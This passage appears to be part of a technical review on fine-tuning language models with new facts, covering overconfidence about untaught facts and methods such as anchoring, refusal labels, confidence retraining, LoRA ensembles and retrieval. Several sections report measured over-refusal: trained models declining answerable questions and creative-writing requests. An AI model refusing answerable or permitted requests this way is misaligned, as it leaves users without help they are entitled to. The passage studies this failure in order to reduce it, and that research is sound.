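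This is overconfidence in the strict sense, on questions outside the training data. But Xie and colleagues did not sort the questions into known and unknown, and the base model could answer most of them. Their format also did not allow the model to abstain. It is unclear whether the method would restrain confidence about a contract the model was never taught about, since none of the training examples would be a question the model ought to decline.

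For the two ARC sets, the best anchor was the pretrained model without any fine-tuning, which was the worst anchor in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. The answer format probably explains the difference. Xie and colleagues read the model's probabilities only for the letters of the options, so the model gives usable predictions even before fine-tuning. When answering in free text, a model first has to learn what an answer looks like.

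### When the earlier model is the wrong target

Anchoring a model to its earlier behavior preserves its errors as well as its uncertainty. The base models that Shen and colleagues used abstained on unknown questions, but the Llama model in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* mostly guessed even before fine-tuning, and a perfect anchor would have preserved that guessing. If the base model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the wrong city for an unfamiliar person, the penalty discourages training from changing that probability. Before anchoring a model, a developer should therefore test it on questions about facts it has not seen, in the format users will encounter.

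Training can also leave the model more uncertain than the new facts justify. SEAT's altered question is in effect about a colleague of the twenty employees who was not in the training data, and its target probability for Paris is the base model's 0.10, although the new facts justify 0.43. A weaker penalty would let the probability rise, but there is no reason to expect it to stop at 0.43. The developer could withhold some of the new facts from training and choose the value of γ that gives the lowest loss on them. That works only if the withheld facts resemble the cases that users will ask about.

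Because the altered questions have a different subject, training on them doesn't directly penalize justified inferences about Clara Lindqvist herself, such as that she lives in France. It could, however, discourage justified inferences from one employee to another.

An early checkpoint might make a better target than the base model. The small model of Zucchet and colleagues learned how common each answer was before it became overconfident about people it had not seen in training. A checkpoint saved between those two stages would have an estimate for Paris that reflects the taught employees. It could replace the base model as the target on SEAT's altered questions, though none of these three studies tested that combination. But abstention can disappear very early in training, perhaps before the model has learned the frequencies. In that case, the checkpoint would make calibrated guesses but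 never decline to answer.

SEAT also depends on its invented subjects resembling the real ones that users will ask about. Shen and colleagues generated the names at random, following the procedures of the datasets they trained on, so in the contract experiments the altered companies looked just like the untaught ones. The imaginary sports and creatures in the main test also have random-looking names. The names on a real supplier list would not match randomly generated ones in this way. Kaplan and colleagues found, using invented towns, that random identifiers overlap much less with real names than name-like inventions do, so a penalty applied to random names may not prevent overconfidence about real ones.

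The associative memory shows how much this could matter. Suppose Lindqvist and Lindgren overlap by 0.8 as before, while ten invented names overlap by 0.8 with one another but by only 0.4 with the two women. Holding the ten answers fixed now reduces Lindgren's share of the correction from 0.80 to only 0.75, instead of to 0.09, and her probability for Paris from 0.86 to 0.83. The training log would not reveal the problem, because the penalty would be near zero on every altered question. A developer can reduce the risk by drawing replacement names from the same population as the real ones, for example by recombining the first names and surnames of actual staff and checking that no new name belongs to a real employee.

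SEAT's altered questions change only the subject, replacing it with an unfamiliar one, so they also don't cover untaught facts about familiar names, such as Lindqvist's birthday. A model could satisfy the penalty by learning to abstain when it doesn't recognise the name, and still invent the birthday.

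## Can different training data prevent the overconfidence?

Anchoring adds a penalty to the loss. A developer can also keep the same loss and change the training examples, either by removing those with facts the base model doesn't already know or by adding examples of how to say "I don't know".

### Removing what the model does not know

Long training answers often mix familiar claims with obscure ones. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, propose UNIT-cut, which splits each answer into single claims and estimates how sure the base model is of each. At every token of a claim, it takes the most likely alternatives, and a second model judges whether each would keep the meaning or contradict it. This gives the ratio

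r = P(tokens that keep the meaning) / P(tokens that keep or contradict the meaning).

The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these ratios. Suppose the base model gives Paris a probability of 0.10 in "Clara Lindqvist lives in Paris" and divides the rest among nine other cities. The ratio for "Paris" is then 0.10, and if every other token has a ratio of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.90. UNIT-cut treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unknown, and a language model rewrites the answers without them. UNIT-cut therefore removes a quarter of the claims whether the base model learned nearly all of them in pretraining or almost none.

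Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long answers from seven fields and then asked it for 500 biographies. After ordinary fine-tuning, 50.2% of its claims were true, compared with 70.5% after UNIT-cut. A judge model rated the UNIT-cut answers less informative, at 10.0 instead of 15.6. UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims by only 4.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare UNIT-cut with two methods of their own. Recall Rewrite tests which claims the base model knows. A stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left. Evidence Rewrite starts from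 the base model's own answer to a factual question and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations and asked the model for biographies of 500 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of supported claims.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
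| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

UNIT-cut eliminated about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite eliminated more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones, largely because the model refused to write half of the biographies. Its factuality score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but the score counts a refusal as fully correct, so refusals account for about 50 of the 76.4 points. The biographies include both people whose facts the base model had learned and people whose facts it had not, so the results don't separate spillover from forgetting.

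Another experiment by Becker and colleagues is more informative about abstention. They made three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and the sets differed only in how many of the answers' factual claims the base model already knew.

| Known share of the factual claims | Refusals on 500 biographies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 214 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 0% | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of examples of answering and of refusing, so the amount of practice at answering cannot explain the difference. New facts in the answers evidently kept the model from learning when to refuse. The studies of lost abstention discussed earlier did not control for this. However, Becker and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, so it was learning to refuse rather than losing an existing habit of refusing. The answers also contained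 fewer claims when the model knew fewer of them, with an average of 12.6 claims at 0% known and 16.5 at 100%.

Removing unknown claims makes sense when fine-tuning is meant to teach a style or a task, and Becker and colleagues state that adding facts is not their goal. For developers who do want to add facts, these methods remove the material they want to teach. Recall Rewrite would delete the home cities from the employee records. UNIT-cut would delete the quarter of claims to which the base model gave the lowest probability, but the other new facts would remain and cause side effects. These developers could still use the methods on any general conversations in the same training set.

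### Labelling what the model does not know

Other methods keep the unknown facts and teach the model to express doubt about them. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It has the base model answer each training question once, then labels the question certain if the answer matches the reference and uncertain if it doesn't. The training example keeps the true answer in both cases and adds "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge. A variant has the model answer each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain.

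Zhang and colleagues scored how well the models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On MMLU subjects that were in the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On other MMLU subjects, it scored 77.4 and 67.4. The gains were less consistent in smaller models. On a second dataset, R-tuning lowered LLaMA-7B's score outside the training subjects from 78.1 to 74.6.

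On three sets of unanswerable questions, models trained with R-tuning refused to answer 87–99% of the questions, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1–35%. But the test included no answerable questions, so it could not measure how often the models refused questions they could have answered.

UNIT-ref, also from Wu and colleagues, estimates uncertainty for each claim in a long answer, as UNIT-cut does. It leaves the answer intact and appends a "reflection" that lists the uncertain claims. For example, an answer about Paris might end with a note that the model is unsure of the population figure. The new facts stay in the training data, and users learn which claims to check.

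*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the division into known and unknown with a score. The base model answers each training question five times, each time after different solved examples, and a judge model marks the answers. The knowledge score k is the share that is correct. It sets the weight of the example in the loss,

w = (5k + 1) / 6,

so a fully known fact has a weight of 1 and an unknown one a weight of 1/6. If k is zero, the target is the true answer followed by a special "I don't know" marker. This method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, lets the model answer first and express doubt afterwards. When the researchers replaced the whole answer with the marker instead, accuracy on general questions fell from 29.8% to 21.2%.

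They compared the method with their own version of R-tuning on Llama 3.2-3B. On general questions like those in the training data, the model trained with knowledge-weighted fine-tuning attached the marker to 56% of wrong answers and 11% of correct ones. The R-tuned model attached it to 90% of wrong answers but also 50% of correct ones. The differences were similar for medical and science questions.

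The table shows how often the marker appeared with each method on questions outside the training data. NEC contains questions about concepts with invented names, and RefuNQ contains ordinary questions made unanswerable by replacing some of their nouns with names of things that do not exist.

| Test set | R-tuning, answerable | R-tuning, unanswerable | Knowledge-weighted, answerable | Knowledge-weighted, unanswerable |
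|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 94% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| RefuNQ | 88% | 95% | 47% | 67% |
| SelfAware | 87% | 78% | 42% | 16% |

R-tuning's high refusal rates on unanswerable questions are therefore much less impressive than they first appear, at least for this small model. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions somewhat better on NEC and RefuNQ, but on SelfAware the model expresses doubt more often about answerable questions than about unanswerable ones. Some of the doubt about answerable questions is justified, because the model cannot answer many of them. But on RefuNQ, the model also expressed doubt about 20% of its correct answers after knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, and 73% after R-tuning.

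These studies tested the models on new questions and did not report how well the models had learned the unknown facts in their training data. R-tuning and UNIT-ref train on those facts in full, so models should learn them. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning trains on them at a sixth of the weight, which should slow the learning.

### Labels that go out of date

Suppose a developer uses R-tuning to teach a model the employees' home cities. The base model hasn't learned any of them, so every training example ends with "I am unsure". After enough passes, the model correctly answers that Clara Lindqvist lives in Paris, but it has also learned to add that it is unsure. That label was correct before training, and the training made it false. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning has the same problem, because every record has a knowledge score of zero and so gets the same weight and the same marker. If the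 developer replaces the answers with "I don't know", the label stays true, but the model never learns the cities.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a "dynamic conflict" between labels made before training and what the model knows later. They showed that it can arise even when training doesn't teach the facts in question. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions it already answered well, then retested it on the questions where it had given the right option a probability below 0.5. That probability rose on 69% of them. This figure includes even tiny rises, so in practice the model may still not have known many of the answers. Among free-text quiz questions the model had usually got wrong, its share of correct answers rose on at most 23%.

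Their method, CRaFT, uses this practice run to choose which questions to label "I don't know". It drops every question on which the model improved, then picks the questions with the least certain answers from the rest. Because the practice run uses only familiar facts, it can't show which labels will become false when a developer teaches new facts directly. But the developer already knows that the labels on the taught facts will become false. Refusal examples will remain true only if they are about individuals the model will never be taught about.

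### Refusal examples about untaught people

In a hypothetical example, a developer who has the records of 100 employees could invent 100 more people with similar names. The training data would word the question identically for both groups, giving the true city for each employee and "I don't know" for each invented person. Experience replay also adds examples of abstention, but they don't have to resemble the taught facts.

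The number of invented people affects whether the model abstains. At first, the model can't distinguish them from the employees, so the best it can do is what Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess", which gives each reply a probability equal to its share of the examples. If 60 of the 100 employees live in Paris and there are 100 invented people, "I don't know" gets 100/200, or 0.50, and Paris gets 60/200, or 0.30, so the most likely reply is to abstain. With only 25 invented people, "I don't know" gets 25/125, or 0.20, and Paris gets 60/125, or 0.48, so the model would answer Paris when asked about a stranger.

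To learn the cities, the model then has to tell the employees from the invented people, and it may use a shortcut. Suppose 90 of the employees have ordinary names and all the invented people have unusual ones, such as Odra Venn. If the model refuses to answer questions about anyone with an unusual name, it gives the right reply in 190 of the 200 training examples. The table shows what would happen if the model followed this rule.

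| Person asked about | Right reply | Reply under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, ordinary name (Clara Lindqvist) | Paris | Paris |
| Taught, unusual name (Ixora Quell) | Her city | "I don't know" |
| Untaught, unusual name (Odra Venn) | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Untaught, ordinary name (Clara Lindgren) | "I don't know" | An invented city |

A developer who tested only Lindqvist and Venn would find no mistakes. Testing Quell would reveal the shortcut early in training, but the model may later memorise the ten exceptions it was taught. The decisive test is to ask about someone with an ordinary name, such as Lindgren, whom the model was never taught about. As with SEAT, making the invented names by recombining those of real staff would prevent the problem.

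The model could also memorise "I don't know" as the answer for each of the 100 invented people. It would then reply correctly about Venn but invent a city for anyone new. The test must therefore use names that appear in neither list. The developer can also make memorising harder by inventing new people for every pass through the data.

However, matching the names closely can make the model refuse questions about the employees it was taught. Training teaches it to answer "Paris" for Lindqvist and "I don't know" for an invented person with a similar name. Because the two names' keys overlap, each correction partly undoes the other. Zhu and colleagues call such opposing labels on similar questions a "static conflict" and consider it a main cause of needless refusals. The developer should therefore check that the model still answers questions about the taught employees.

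A model can also learn a shortcut from the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of all test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend always including the instruction. A developer who can't control the prompt should test the model without the instruction.

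Like SEAT's altered questions, examples about strangers may not stop the model from inventing Lindqvist's birthday. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested refusal training on questions that the model gets wrong by drawing on what it associates with the subject. The trained model refused only 33% of them. The developer could add questions about details missing from the taught employees' records, again with "I don't know" as the answer.

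It is unclear whether the refusals would still work alongside so many new facts. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, 302 refusals had little effect once half of the factual claims in the answers were new. But those refusals covered many different subjects and made up only about 15% of the examples, compared with half in this design.

### Over-refusal and invention

Training a model to refuse reduces the number of both wrong and right answers it gives. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it on TriviaQA questions and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a different dataset.

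| Method | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Refusal labels for questions the model got wrong | 45.4% | 13.2% | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 19.0% | 27.5% |

If a model refused at random, it would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers would stay the same. On TriviaQA, refusal training raised this ratio from 2.0 to 3.4 with ordinary refusal labels and to 4.0 with CRaFT. On Natural Questions, the ratio started at 0.68 and ended at 0.67 with ordinary labels and 0.69 with CRaFT, so the refusals were hardly better than random. The prompt alone raised it to 0.81. However, refusal training did help Llama 2 7B on Natural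 Questions.

Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends partly on how often the model would have been right. On the biographies, Recall Rewrite led Becker and colleagues' model to make 2.8 fewer unsupported claims for each supported claim it lost. On a second test, which covered about 500 varied entities such as places and companies, the model was already right much more often, and it avoided only 0.7 unsupported claims for each supported claim it lost.

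Becker and colleagues also tested the same model on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Test set | Unanswerable refused, original answers | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, original answers | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
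| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Needless refusals rose more than justified ones on FalseQA, but less on NEC and RefuNQ. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, which did not require it to know any facts.

Refusing to name a city for an untaught employee loses few correct answers, because a guess would usually be wrong. Correct answers are lost mainly when the model refuses questions about taught employees or questions the base model could already answer. Suppose the refusal examples cut the rate of invented cities for untaught employees from 100% to 10%, but also make the model refuse 5% of questions about taught employees. If users ask 1,000 questions, half about untaught employees and half about taught ones, the model gives 450 fewer invented answers and 25 fewer good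 ones. If only 50 of the questions are about untaught employees, it gives 45 fewer invented answers and about 48 fewer good ones.

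## Can confidence be corrected separately from the facts?

Refusal examples change what the model learns from its training data, and they can reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. A developer could instead fine-tune the model on the facts and correct its confidence afterwards, either by retraining its self-ratings or by computing a separate confidence score.

### Retraining self-ratings after an update

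Fu and colleagues found some evidence that a model handles facts and self-ratings in different layers. In Qwen2.5 models, the signal behind the self-rating was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier research had located factual associations about a third of the way through. When the factual training was followed by training on self-ratings, AUROC (the chance that a correct answer has a higher rating than a wrong one) rose above its original level in all seven models they compared, and the models kept most of their gain in accuracy.

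The repair can also go wrong. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered 73.5% of questions exactly right after both rounds of training, but only 8.6% when the researchers doubled the learning rate. Two Llama 2 models learned the facts, but their self-ratings were still no better than chance after training.

The full method of Fu and colleagues has three stages:

1. **Teach the facts with small corrections.** The model writes 32 replies to each training question. If a reply names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the researchers replace only her name with Jane Austen's. The loss covers only the answer, not the text around it. They save several checkpoints during this stage.
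2. **Train the self-ratings.** A second LoRA adapter learns to say whether the model can answer each question. The correct label depends on the checkpoint, so it can change from "no" to "yes" as the model learns the fact. This avoids the outdated labels that R-tuning produces.
3. **Reward good decisions.** The model reasons briefly, says whether it can answer, and then answers or explains why it can't. A correct answer to a question within its knowledge earns 2 points, and a wrong answer to a question beyond it loses 2. A valid explanation for declining such a question earns 0.5, while declining a question it could have answered loses 1.

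The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA questions left out of the training.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.402 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.546 | 0.519 | 0.500 |
| Stage 1 | 0.679 | 0.603 | 0.442 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.333 |
| All three stages | 0.692 | 0.809 | 0.308 |

Bias is calculated from the model's "yes" or "no" replies when asked whether it can answer each question. The illusion rate is the share of "yes" replies among questions it answered wrongly, and the omission rate is the share of "no" replies among questions it answered correctly. Bias is the average of the two rates, with a minus sign if the omission rate is higher. A model that always replies "yes" has a bias of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A model that replies "yes" or "no" at random also has a bias of 0.5 in size, although it favours neither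 reply. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model replied "yes" for almost every question.

Ordinary fine-tuning probably does less damage than the AUROC of 0.519 suggests, since three further runs with a larger batch size averaged 0.627. The improvement in self-ratings is more stable. Repeating the third stage gave an average AUROC of 0.811, though the average accuracy of 0.680 was barely above the base model's. EliCal, an existing method for training confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on a model that had learned no new facts, but lowered accuracy somewhat. The full method therefore restores good self-ratings after an update but doesn't make them better than was possible before the update.

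Results on the left-out questions again reflect both overconfidence about untaught neighbours and forgetting. The illusion rate is more relevant to untaught facts than AUROC, since it covers only questions the model gets wrong. The rate fell from 0.683 in the base model to 0.432 after all three stages. Some of those wrong answers may still concern facts the model knew before training.

Two other tests are less encouraging. Fu and colleagues took 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its average self-rating was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same. A fine-tuned model that always places Clara Lindgren in Paris might therefore rate itself highly on that question. On SelfAware, which includes many unanswerable questions, the fully trained model said "no" to 70% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 90% for the base model.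 It therefore made more false claims of knowledge, although its ratings were better overall because the base model had also said "no" to 61% of the questions it got right.

The self-ratings also go out of date. When Fu and colleagues taught the model two more batches of facts without retraining the confidence adapter, the illusion rate rose from 0.455 to 0.752. When they retrained the adapter after each batch, the rate fell to 0.195.

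Once the model has learned every employee record in the training data, the correct self-rating for each of those employees is "yes", so the adapter may learn in the second stage to say "yes" whenever someone asks where an employee lives. To prevent this, the developer could withhold some employees from the factual training and include them in the second stage, labeled "no" at every checkpoint unless the model happens to guess correctly.

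### Disagreement between adapters

When a model makes up a home for Tomasz Bello, an employee it was never taught about, its answer is one of many that fit the training data equally well. Repeating the fine-tuning from a different random start might produce a different answer. Several versions fine-tuned this way should therefore agree on taught facts and disagree on untaught ones.

Many users don't have enough memory to store several full copies of a large model. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) instead trained several LoRA adapters for one shared model, which improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. In an invented example of such an ensemble, each of five adapters gives its top-ranked city a probability of 0.91 and each of nine others 0.01.

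| Employee | Favourite cities of the five adapters | Top probability after averaging | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Lindqvist (taught) | Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris | 0.91 | 0 |
| Tomasz Bello (untaught) | Lyon, Oslo, Paris, Rome, Vienna | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| Clara Lindgren (untaught) | Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris | 0.91 | 0 |

The last column is the mutual information,

disagreement = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of each adapter's probabilities.

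For Bello, this is 1.81 − 0.50 = 1.31 nats, so the ensemble reveals that his city is a guess even though every adapter is confident. If the ten cities are equally common, averaging also lowers the expected loss for people like him from 4.15 to 3.13. That is still above the no-knowledge baseline of 2.30, so some overconfidence remains.

Low disagreement doesn't prove that the model knows the answer. If every adapter gave each city a probability of 0.10, disagreement would be zero, but the high entropy would still show that the model was uncertain. For Lindgren, both disagreement and entropy are low, so the ensemble is no more useful than a single adapter.

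Adapters can agree wrongly about Lindgren because they share a base model in which her key overlaps with Lindqvist's. In the associative memory, suppose training adjusts only the matrix B of each adapter and leaves A at its random starting values. With a rank of 8 and an overlap of 0.8, Lindgren receives on average 0.8 of Lindqvist's correction, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 between adapters. If the logit of Paris rises by 5 for Lindqvist, it rises by about 4 ± 1.2 for Lindgren, so nearly all the adapters favour Paris. For a name with no overlap, the average share is zero and the standard deviation is 0.41. Random effects of this size, added up over many taught employees, favour different cities in different adapters. Disagreement between adapters is therefore least reliable for the names that most resemble taught ones.

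The adapters can also share a bias toward over-represented answers, like the one reported in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. If five adapters were all biased toward the same answer, their answers would not differ.

In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained ensembles of five adapters for Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. On common-sense questions, individual adapters became overconfident with longer training, but they made different mistakes, so averaging their predictions greatly reduced the rise in loss. Averaging made no significant difference on two smaller datasets covering social sciences and technical subjects.

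Disagreement among the adapters was also a weak guide to whether a question came from the training subject. After training on technical subjects, the adapters disagreed more about new technical questions than about the other subjects. After longer training on common sense, the ensemble became more confident in some wrong answers about social sciences. The experiment didn't separate taught facts from untaught ones, but it shows that adapters can agree on a wrong answer.

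For longer answers, one can measure how much the adapters disagree at each token, as *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) does for code. Adapters agree on most tokens in code because the syntax determines them, so predictable tokens can distort average disagreement just as they distort average confidence.

### Cheaper ways to sample models

Bayesian adapters aim for a similar effect with a single round of training. They learn a probability distribution over sets of weights instead of one set. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the fact that a LoRA update is a sum of r simple matrices. They give each one a random switch:

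ΔW = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + zᵣbᵣaᵣ,

where bⱼ is a column of B, aⱼ is a row of A, and zⱼ is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. Training learns the matrices together with the probability that each switch is on, and a KL penalty keeps those probabilities near a preset value. To answer a question, the method averages the model's predictions over ten random settings of the switches. They report much better calibration on reasoning tests with no loss of accuracy.

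All the settings share the same B and A. This keeps resource use low, but it probably makes the settings more likely than separately trained adapters to agree on a wrong answer about Lindgren.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their version of LoRA reduced calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and needed about 1.2 times the resources to train. They tested it on common sense, mathematics and language modelling. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) found in *BaLoRA* that their method's uncertainty tracked errors more closely than a LoRA ensemble's did, but the task was to predict a property of porous materials.

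Adding noise can also vary a model's answers without extra training. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) added small random numbers to the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-chat and compared ten answers to each question. On school mathematics problems, this made wrong answers easier to detect. However, if fine-tuning has made "Paris" by far the most likely answer for Lindgren, small amounts of noise may not change it.

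### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Users usually see a model's words rather than its probabilities, so a model could learn to add a number to its answer, such as "my confidence is 0.75". Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to do this in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each question and calculated how often the most common one appeared. They then converted that frequency into a confidence score, based on how often answers with a similar frequency had been correct, and trained the model to state the score. Without this conversion, calibration error on one set of academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

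The table shows how well this skill carried over to new subjects after GPT-4.1-mini had trained on academic questions, mathematics and trivia.

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

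The model became better at ranking its answers in all three subjects, but its stated confidence on TruthfulQA was less accurate than before. Training the model to rate one answer at a time did not reliably help it judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it on these comparisons did not help it rate single answers. Training on both tasks gave better single-answer ratings in the new subjects than training on ratings alone.

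Accuracy hardly changed, because the training used the models' own most common answers and taught them no new facts. If a developer then trained the model on employee records, consistency might no longer predict accuracy in the same way. A model that had learned to state a confidence of 0.8 when its answers were consistent might also state 0.8 for Lindgren, although consistent answers about people like her are right only one time in ten. After the update, the developer would have to refit the conversion from consistency to confidence, using employees left out of the training.

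### Editing in a chosen level of doubt

Knowledge editing normally makes one answer as probable as possible. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoftEdit, which instead sets a target probability for each of several answers. For each edited question, SoftEdit learns a small change to the model's last layer and stores it outside the model. It applies the change only when a new question is close to the edited one and a small judge model classifies it as a paraphrase.

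The SoftEdit experiments used three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights and common-sense questions to which people had given a range of answers. The target for each answer was the share of people who gave it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the edited models scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the edited questions, 0.70 to 0.73 on paraphrases, and 0.47 to 0.52 on related questions with different target shares. Before editing, the models scored at most 0.17 on any of these three sets.

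A developer could use this method to give Paris a probability of 0.43 for one new employee. But the stored change would apply only to paraphrases of that one question, so the developer would need a separate edit for every stranger users might ask about.

### Thresholds that stop working

A model can also express doubt by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction includes every answer whose probability is above a threshold. It uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold that gives the desired coverage, which is the percentage of the time that the set contains the right answer, such as 90%. A larger set indicates more doubt, ranging from one city when the model is confident to all ten when it can't rule any out.

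Fine-tuning can make the threshold unreliable while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained models on one language task after another and kept using the original thresholds. In one extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while its accuracy changed by no more than three points. A smaller model's coverage on a reasoning task fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on an unrelated task, although its accuracy changed by only two points.

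Coverage can fall even when accuracy doesn't, because fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of all the answers without changing which one is highest. In one series of tests, changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in coverage loss, while shifts in the probabilities given to the correct answers explained 89%. Ten standard methods for preventing forgetting still left coverage losses of 22 to 30 points on Llama-3 8B.

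Refitting the thresholds works much better. On a demanding sequence of tasks, coverage fell by 33.1 points with the original thresholds. Fitting one new threshold for all tasks cut the loss to 5.6 points, and fitting a separate threshold for each task on 200 examples cut it to 1.8. These were classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the study measures a loss of calibration on earlier tasks rather than overconfidence about facts the model was never taught.

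The same approach could fail badly for employees if the developer sets the threshold using a mix of people the model was taught about and people it wasn't. Suppose 90% of them were in the training data, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right city for each one. For each of the rest, it assigns 0.91 to a city that is right one time in ten. A threshold of 0.90 then produces sets with a single city. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, which meets the target even though coverage for the untaught employees is only 10%.

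Separate thresholds would solve this, but the software would have to identify which employees the model was taught about. It could look up each name in a list, but that list could also include the home cities, and then the software wouldn't need the model to supply them.

### Keeping the facts outside the weights

In its basic form, retrieval-augmented generation stores new facts in a searchable database and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When someone asks where Clara Lindqvist lives, the software finds her record and puts it in the prompt. Because the weights don't change, adding Lindqvist's record can't affect the model's answer about Lindgren or remove its tendency to abstain.

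Qiu and colleagues' results show why the search step matters. Besides SoftEdit and fine-tuning, they tested two editing methods that leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores changes to the model's internal activity and applies them when a question is close enough to an edited one. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. The table gives the range across the three language models.

| Method | Correct on edited questions | Correct on paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged |
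|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97–0.98 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.20–0.34 |
| GRACE | 0.34–0.59 | 0.09–0.35 | 0.96–1.00 |
| IKE | 0.23–0.85 | 0.18–0.71 | 0.49–0.59 |
| SoftEdit | 0.98 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.69–0.77 |

GRACE left nearly all unrelated answers intact but often failed when the wording changed. IKE changed about half of the unrelated answers, even though it didn't change the weights, because text in the prompt also influences the model. The base model answered the unrelated questions correctly, so the last column measures the loss of known answers rather than overconfidence about untaught facts.

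A search by similarity can also reintroduce the confusion between names. If Lindgren has no record, the software may retrieve Lindqvist's, and the model may answer "Paris". Fu and colleagues found that related but incorrect text can raise a model's confidence. When they put such sentences before 1,460 quiz questions, their trained model's average self-rated confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.40.

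For structured records, the software can require an exact match on the name or employee number and reply that it has no record if nothing matches. This is harder for a law firm's case files, where the answer may be spread over several documents and the user may not know the name of the case. If the search finds nothing and the software passes the question to the model anyway, a base model that tends to guess will still guess.

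Looking up single records also doesn't teach the model what the records have in common. A search for a new colleague's name returns nothing, so the software would have to count the cities in all 20 records to reach the justified confidence of 0.43 for Paris.
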